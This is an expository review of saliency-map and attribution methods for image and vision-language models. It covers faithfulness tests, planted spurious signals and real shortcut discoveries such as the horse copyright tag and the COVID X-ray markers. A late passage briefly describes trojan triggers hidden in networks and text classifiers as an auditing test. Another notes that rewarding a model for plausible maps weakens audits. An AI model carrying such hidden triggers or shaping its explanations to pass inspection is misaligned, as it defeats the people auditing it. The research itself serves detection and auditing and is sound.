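As with occlusion, the probability may drop simply because the altered image is unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard convolutional network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike its training data.

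Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the pixels marked as most important, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the marked pixels were informative, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of them informative, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless variables first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the variables were gone and only informative ones remained.

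The main experiment tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, with five newly trained networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

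ROAR has a serious drawback for auditors because it tests new networks instead of the one they want to check. Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and a faithful map marks the token. If ROAR removes the token from every image, the new networks can learn to use the lungs, and their accuracy may hardly fall. The map then scores poorly, although it marked the fault the auditor was looking for. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant source of information is removed. They consider a drop good evidence that the pixels mattered to the original model, but the absence of a drop is much harder to interpret.

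Retraining tests also favour blurry maps. On a set of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but smoothing the maps alone brought the paper's own method level with Grad-CAM. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When the removed pixels are scattered, a new network can learn to fill the gaps from their neighbours, which it cannot do when a whole patch is missing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurriness in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test designed to keep the altered images realistic.

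In a transformer, attention masking can stop the network from attending to the selected patches. This removes them from the calculation directly, without replacing them with black squares or another artificial colour, though the network still has to work with fewer patches than usual.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with three kinds of fill colour. Their transformer sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients.

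| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Every method is clearly better than random with attention masking, but with black masking the methods are almost indistinguishable from random maps, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, and the black patches apparently ruined the scans within a few steps, whichever patches the map selected. The values in the black column are not far above one third, which would be a three-class model's average confidence over the classes if its output no longer depended on the scan.

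The order of the two best methods also depends on the masking. Gradient Attention Rollout comes first with black, Grad-CAM comes first with white and with the darkest value, and they tie with attention masking. These differences are well within the margins of error, so the study does not establish which method is better. Readers cannot compare deletion results from studies that use different masking, since even the random map's score ranges from 0.355 to 0.512 depending on the masking. Poolpol and colleagues tested only one model, which classified 57% of the test scans correctly. They argue that a map should be faithful to a poor model too, but they leave open whether a stronger model would produce the same ranking of methods.

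### Other architectures and other methods

Most of the evidence for particular methods comes from convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven kinds of transformer, using the same 1,000 photographs. Their clearest results are for localisation, meaning whether the brightest point of the map falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.

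| Map | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (original transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

A random point falls inside the box about 61% of the time, so Grad-CAM did worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2. That network uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information from the whole picture to every location, and its last features vary much less between locations than those of Swin-B. Across all eight networks, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A method's good results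 on a convolutional network are therefore a poor reason to trust it on a newer model.

Localisation tests are closer to measuring whether a map looks plausible than whether it is faithful to the network, because the network may really have used the background. The box is also a lenient target because it can include background around the object. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map lay within the object's exact outline, and no method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 with the box to 0.51 with the outline.

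Their direct tests of faithfulness were less informative. The faithfulness correlation test changes random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with larger attributions change the output more. A perfect score would be 1, but every average was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The settings may partly explain these results. Each run changed only 224 of 50,176 pixels, and the researchers had converted all attributions to absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. They limit their conclusion to this common configuration. In a second test, which removes pixels step by step, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on one of the transformers. The differences between methods on this test were just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

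Methods can also disagree about a single image. In the 2025 workshop paper *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared maps of the same convolutional network on everyday photographs. The overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME (the area both marked divided by the area either marked) was often below 0.4. Two regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.4 share about 57% of their area. Other pairs of methods had similarly low overlaps.

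Disagreement between Grad-CAM and LIME doesn't prove that either map is wrong, since the two methods calculate different quantities. Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between maps as a sign of stability, and suspecting an artifact where one map differs sharply from the rest. But agreement is weak evidence too, since several methods may mark an object just because it stands out. An operator who sees only one map won't know whether another method would have marked a different place.

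### Attention as an explanation

Attention maps have been controversial since researchers first used them to explain text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights can lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to take the whole model into account. A small example supports both sides. If two tokens both pass on the value 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same mixture as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights cannot show which token was necessary. But the network computed one particular set of weights, and swapping them by hand creates a state that the rest of the network would not have produced.

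Recent tests on vision-language models mostly avoid this argument by removing the regions with high attention and checking whether the answer changes. *AnswerMap* reports such a test on the open model Qwen3-VL-4B. The questions were about text in photographs, and the model had already answered them correctly. Each method chose 8 of 64 cells to cover in grey.

| Cells chosen by | Answers that changed |
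|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% |
| Relevancy propagation (attention combined with gradients) | 36.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% |
| Random choice | 8.2% |

Blurring the cells instead of covering them gave nearly the same figures, so the results probably don't depend on the grey colour. However, the test favours occlusion, because occlusion also selects cells by covering them in grey. Attention did poorly partly because much of it goes to "sink" tokens, which receive large weights in many images but are unrelated to the question. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, covering the cells chosen by the best attention layer changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for random cells.

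Gong and colleagues also found that raw attention performed poorly. They removed the 15% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how probable the model's original caption remained, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the intact one. Lower scores indicate that a method better identified the pixels the model relied on. The scores were 59 for their own map of direct contributions, 64 for AttnLRP, 72 for attention rollout, 79 for raw attention and 82 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was therefore among the worst methods here, although it was one of the two best on the breast scans. In the reverse test, which adds pixels back, AttnLRP did slightly better than the map of direct contributions once 30% of the pixels were restored.

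Gong and colleagues then used their maps to train the model, rewarding it when more of the map lay inside a box that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. They describe this as making the model's reasoning more faithful, but agreement with human boxes is what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness. This training also makes the maps less useful to an auditor, because a map that looks right is weaker evidence that a model is sound if the model was rewarded for producing such maps.

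Some attention maps do identify regions the model needs. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find the relevant parts of an image. Hiding the regions this component attended to most reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Attention weights can therefore be faithful in one model or component and misleading in another, so developers have to test the model or component whose attention they intend to display.

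Even if a map marks regions that matter to the model, an operator still needs to know whether the answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that a sharply focused attention map indicates a reliable answer. In three families of models, the correlation between focus and correctness was 0.001 (confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). Yet hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models needed information from those patches. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same drops in accuracy. It also reports that a classifier given 11 measurements of attention distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 52% to 55% of the time. A more complex classifier for a single type of model did better, scoring 0.725 on a scale where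 0.5 is guessing.

Where attention goes may be more informative than how focused it is. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) measured how much of the attention between image patches involved the objects relevant to the question. The share was 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. But the researchers used human annotations to locate those objects, and an operator who could already identify them might not need the model's help. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that models often attend to the right evidence and still give a wrong answer.

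## Experiments with deliberately faulty models

When experimenters build a fault into a model, they know what is wrong and can check whether a display helps people find the fault. These experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether an auditor can use a saliency map or a factor display to catch a bad model.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs. They chose pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

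"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes a test of a classifier deliberately trained on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME's displays for the same photographs and answered again.

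| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without LIME. Being asked the same question twice may have made some students suspicious. The two mistakes were also a clue that the model was using snow, and almost half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any display.

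*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reuses the husky-and-wolf problem in a larger study, with 1,150 online participants across all its scenarios, and adds controls that the original lacked. Some participants saw no map while they learned how the classifier behaved. Others saw an older kind of map, which marks whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. Seeing this map made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than seeing no map.

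Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they added ten meaningless features to product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, except in the final test data. Simulated users chose between two classifiers that looked equally accurate before the final test, and they picked the better one more often with LIME than with a simpler method. But the simulation identified the meaningless features for these users, whereas a real auditor has to work out which features are meaningless.

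### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on four faults: misleading backgrounds in the training pictures, wrong labels on some of those pictures, weights reset to random numbers, and inputs unlike the training data.

The researchers planted the first fault by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The saliency maps reflected this reliance on backgrounds. For each method, the researchers took the map of an empty background, blanked out the area where the animal would be, and compared it with the map of the complete picture. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical.

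This comparison is lenient because it judges each method partly against its own output. The researchers also compared the maps with a plain mask that marks the whole background and none of the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this mask, but VarGrad scored only 0.075, although it scored highest in the first comparison. A map that marks only a few stalks of bamboo would score poorly against the plain mask even if the network used those stalks.

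Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers changed the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared each mislabelled picture's saliency map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer searching for mislabelled pictures would see little unusual. When the researchers reset weights in the upper layers, Guided Backpropagation and related methods failed to show the changes, as in the earlier randomisation tests.

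To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. Plain gradient maps from these networks had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.70 with the map from a proper clothing classifier, but the pixel rankings had a correlation of almost exactly zero. The maps looked alike even though the networks responded to different pixels.

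Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's answers and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
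| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rated the model with misleading backgrounds lower than the normal one when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but the median rating was the same for both models with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said that this faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that those models' answers were wrong.

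People can notice wrong answers without a map. Maps would be most useful for detecting a spurious signal, which ordinary testing can miss, but participants were least certain about this fault. Adebayo and colleagues point out that their participants could judge the answers because they knew about dogs. People checking a model in an unfamiliar field might rely more on the maps.

### Signals that the auditor does not know about

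In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew that the background was the problem, but an engineer who receives a finished model usually has no such information. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. The team planted a signal in the images of only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. The signal was a hospital tag reading MGH, vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background.

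The researchers first checked whether a model used the signal. They took images that lacked the tag and that the model did not assign to the pre-puberty class, and added the tag to each. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to pre-puberty. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

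They then compared maps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** how closely the faulty model's map of an image with the tag resembles an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** how similar the faulty and normal models' maps are for images without the tag. A high value is bad, because nothing about the faulty model's map would alert an auditor.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' maps are for images with the tag. A high value is bad, because a sound model would look faulty.

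These results are for the hand X-rays. The researchers regard similarity values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
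| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the tag can check the maps for images that contain it. The same check fails for the blur, because the maps did not mark it properly even in blurred images. A blur gives a map little to highlight, since it removes detail from a large area, whereas a tag adds sharp-edged letters in one place. A viewer might also not recognise a faint mark spread over the background as a sign of blur.

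Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably warns of an unknown signal. Their similarity figures support this most clearly for Guided Backpropagation. With the other methods, the faulty model's maps were only weakly similar to the normal model's. But an auditor who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison, and a difference on images without the tag would not reveal that a tag was responsible.

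The study also tested TCAV, which scores concepts that people have chosen in advance. TCAV revealed a model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the test was for exactly that concept, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. It worked poorly for blur even then. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores of the faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. A related method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested.

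Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated models on the same five-point scale. The researchers told only one of the two groups that there might be spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced an answer, or only the model's answers.

| Display | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
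|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible signals and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, an improvement that still left people undecided. The medians are also coarse. Among people who knew about possible signals, those who saw only the models' answers rated the faulty model above the normal one.

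*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested LIME, SHAP and three other factor displays on biased models with non-experts. The better people understood a display, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted the model. However, changing a display's design could also make people see less bias and trust the model more, without making the model any fairer.

### Signals missing from the image

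A map of a clean image can be perfectly faithful and still say nothing about a planted tag. Suppose a model's score is

score = 2 × bone + 5 × tag

where "tag" is 1 if the image contains the tag and 0 if it does not. For an X-ray with a bone value of 1 and no tag, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the bone an attribution of 2 and the tag 0. These attributions are correct, because the tag added nothing to this score. An auditor who looked only at such X-rays would conclude that the model relies on bone, although the tag counts for more than twice as much whenever it appears.

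The plain gradient for the tag is 5 whether or not the tag is present, so a gradient map might mark the empty place where the tag usually goes. This helps only if the signal always occupies the same place. In a real network, the neurons that detect the tag may be inactive when it is absent, and then the gradient is zero too.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which saliency maps highlight an empty part of the image. Every training picture of a car had a small white marker in the top left corner, and no picture of a cat did. The network classified 98% of test images correctly with the marker and 63% without it. On test images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was still in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain saliency map. Because there were only two classes, the network may have treated a missing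 marker as evidence for "cat". Such maps would at least give an auditor a reason to ask why an empty corner mattered.

Saliency maps do not always reveal a planted fault. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, but not of cows. Their network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, the Grad-CAM map marked mainly the animal and did not reveal the network's reliance on the square.

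Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training images. Their method first measures how much each training image influenced the answer for a test image. For both images, it calculates the direction in which the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the error. It then takes the cosine of the angle between these directions:

influence = cos(gradient for training image, gradient for test image)

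A value near 1 means learning from the training image also helps with the test image, and a negative value means it hurts. The method then calculates how this influence would change with each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a map over that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps marked the squares.

Bacha and George checked the maps by keeping only the 10% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, then training a network for one more step on those pixels. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. They also added a patch to different proportions of the dog images in a training set. As the patch became more common, the network more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and a larger share of the maps' strongest pixels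 fell on the patch.

But the ships in this experiment also had the patch, so the experiment did not test whether the method can find a signal missing from the test image. The evidence that it can comes from the sheep example. The method also needs the training images, which an outside auditor may not have, and someone still has to recognise the marked area as illegitimate.

### False alarms

The false-alarm results of Adebayo and colleagues suggest that maps can mark a tag even when the model doesn't rely on it, which would make a marked tag weaker evidence of a fault. Even the normal models' maps resembled the ideal map that marks only the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding a known tag but also had the most false alarms, as expected of a method that partly redraws the image.

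Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this more directly with networks that classified pictures as cats or dogs. They trained some networks on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. They trained others with the watermark on half of the pictures of each animal, so it did not help to tell them apart, and a third set without watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

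The networks with the informative watermark had learned to use it. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is guessing) when the watermark became equally common on both animals. But the maps hardly reflected this, with pixels in the watermarked area receiving roughly twice the average importance in all three kinds of network. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

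Some of these highlights may have been accurate. For the networks trained without watermarks, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. That explanation is less convincing for the networks trained with an uninformative watermark, which scored 0.89 with or without it. Either way, an auditor could not tell from a bright watermark on the map whether the network had learned a shortcut.

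The watermark brightened the pictures, and some methods' results depended on how brightness was stored. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with dark pixels stored as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones. The networks did equally well, but one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and a gradient-based version of SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The choice of what counts as zero had the same kind of effect in the experiments with shifted pixel values.

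Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier successes in which a map marked a conspicuous spurious signal, because the map might have marked it whether or not the model relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, pointing out that a simple edge detector can also highlight features that seem relevant to a model's answer. The watermark study did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, and it ignored the signs of the attributions, so its results may not apply to every kind of map.

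### Rules that combine several objects

Most planted faults involve a single signal, but a network may use one signal only when another is present. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested such rules with small black pictures containing any combination of a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, placed at random. They trained networks on seven rules and confirmed that the networks followed them for every combination of objects.

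Two of the rules were simple, such as answering 1 if the large box is present. The other five involved several objects. In one of these, if the large box is present, the answer depends on whether the small box is also present; otherwise it depends on the letter. The researchers counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects.

Most methods met this standard on average for the simple rules, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object made the maps worse even when the rule stayed the same. For the complex rules, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded with every combination of objects, and only for one rule. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but its maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a viewer could not have told which rule a network followed.

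Part of the difficulty is again that a map cannot mark something that is missing. When a picture contains the large box but not the small one, the absence of the small box decides the answer, but there is no place to highlight because the small box could have been anywhere. The methods did even worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Kim and colleagues regard their figures as a rough upper limit on how well the methods would do in more complicated real situations.

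### Checking a repaired model

Once developers know about a spurious signal, they can retrain the network and use maps to check whether the repair worked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied such repairs in a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The networks had to recognise small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The planted signal was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that was associated with the class, or a colour tint over the whole picture.

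One kind of repair penalised attributions outside the clothing during training. It increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures without the misleading pattern rose by at most 1.6 points. Another repair, training the network on additional pictures that showed only the clothing, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller improvements in the maps. The results for the transformer supported the same conclusions, although it made fewer mistakes before the repairs and so had less room to improve.

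In one case, a combination of repairs made the convolutional network more accurate and less dependent on the coloured square, and its maps moved towards the clothing. But when the researchers altered the pixels these maps ranked highest, they found the maps less faithful than before. The repairs had apparently changed the maps more than the network. The unrepaired network's maps could be highly faithful because they marked the square, which that network relied on. An auditor who sees a map move from a tag to the lungs after retraining should therefore also test the model's answers.

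### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Experimenters usually plant a signal that is easy to see, confined to one place and associated with one class. The signals behind real faults are often less clear-cut. Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital across most of an X-ray, and the PORTABLE label is related to how ill a patient is. A method that fails to reveal a planted tag is unlikely to do better on such signals, but success with the tag is weaker evidence that it will reveal them.

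*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes planted faults as a basic sanity check. Its faults were trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. The organisers kept four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) secret until the competition ended. Looking for an unknown trigger is closer to an auditor's situation than confirming a known fault. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested similar faults in text classifiers that explain their answers in words, and concluded that these explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

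Planted faults also tend to be strong. Adebayo and colleagues excluded models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, but many real models may fall in that range. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests intermediate levels of reliance by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images. Its concept-based attributions rose with the classifiers' reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. But that result comes from a series of classifiers with known faults, and an auditor normally has only one model and no such series to compare it with.

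The experiments may be too pessimistic because the unknown-signal measure assumes that the auditor sees only clean images. Test images from the same hospital as the training images will usually include some with the tag. If 5% of the test images have it, an auditor who looks at the maps for 20 random images has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one tagged image. The auditor must still notice the tag and suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must explain the class associated with the tag.

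An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a tag can test this without a saliency map by adding the tag to clean images, as is done for the spurious score. This test also distinguishes a real fault from a false alarm. A chest tube is harder to test this way because someone would have to draw it convincingly into an X-ray.

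## What maps have revealed and missed in real models

Unless someone has planted a fault in a model, researchers have no known answer to compare a map with. A map can lead them to suspect that the model relies on a certain cue, but to confirm this they need to remove or add the cue and measure the output. The best-documented discoveries include this test, but many other published claims about maps do not.

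### The copyright tag on the horses

For years, researchers compared image classifiers using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to examine a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that calculates statistics from small patches of an image and takes a weighted sum of them. The two recognised horses almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right images above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

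Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different maps for the two classifiers. The network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. It was plainly visible, but apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using the dataset.

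The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. This is strong evidence that the map was right, but the faulty model in this well-known case was not a neural network.

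### Sorting thousands of maps

The researchers first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, a program that sorts maps into groups so that a person only has to look at each group. It shrinks all the maps to the same size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. If W is the table of links and D is a diagonal table with the total links of each map, the program calculates the eigenvalues of

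L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are four maps, where maps 1 and 2 resemble only each other, as do maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 also joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value still indicates two groups.

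SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse pictures. Maps in one group marked a horse and rider, and maps in another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. Maps in the other two marked the copyright tag, one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag formed two groups because it was in a different position in each format, so a cue that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

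SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed the evidence of this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. After SpRAy revealed the fault, they filled the margins in other ways, and the network's output changed considerably.

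### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks in the same way. The images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, while those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 taken from scientific publications and other online sources. The networks could therefore get the right answer from any consistent difference between the two collections. On X-rays from Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.

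So the researchers had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at any maps, and they used the maps to find out what it was. Their method, Expected Gradients, is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that technicians add to show the body's left and right sides. The style of these letters differed between the two collections.

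DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. They also moved the shoulders in an X-ray without COVID-19 to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images. Because any pasted patch makes an X-ray look odd, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with at least as large an effect |
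|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the letters of the negative one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the letters of the positive one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

The letters and shoulders clearly mattered for these images. The comparison with random patches makes the test convincing, since a large change alone could have been a reaction to the editing. The shoulder test also shows that a map can miss a cue. The map marked the shoulders only after the researchers had moved them, so nobody could have discovered the cue from the original image's map.

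Testing at another hospital can miss such faults too. Patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative images in the Spanish data, so a network that relied on position would keep part of its apparent skill there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They studied their own copies of published designs, so their results show what this kind of training data can lead to but don't establish what any particular hospital's software did.

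Other researchers have seen similar marks. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a Grad-CAM map shows a prototype COVID-19 detector relying heavily on the letter R in the corner of an X-ray. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of correct positive results mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. More detailed gradient maps also marked wires, tubes and written notes, which the researchers call possible shortcuts. A map alone cannot confirm that a network uses such a cue, because in Clark and colleagues' experiments watermarks were bright even on the maps of networks that had not learned to use them as a shortcut.

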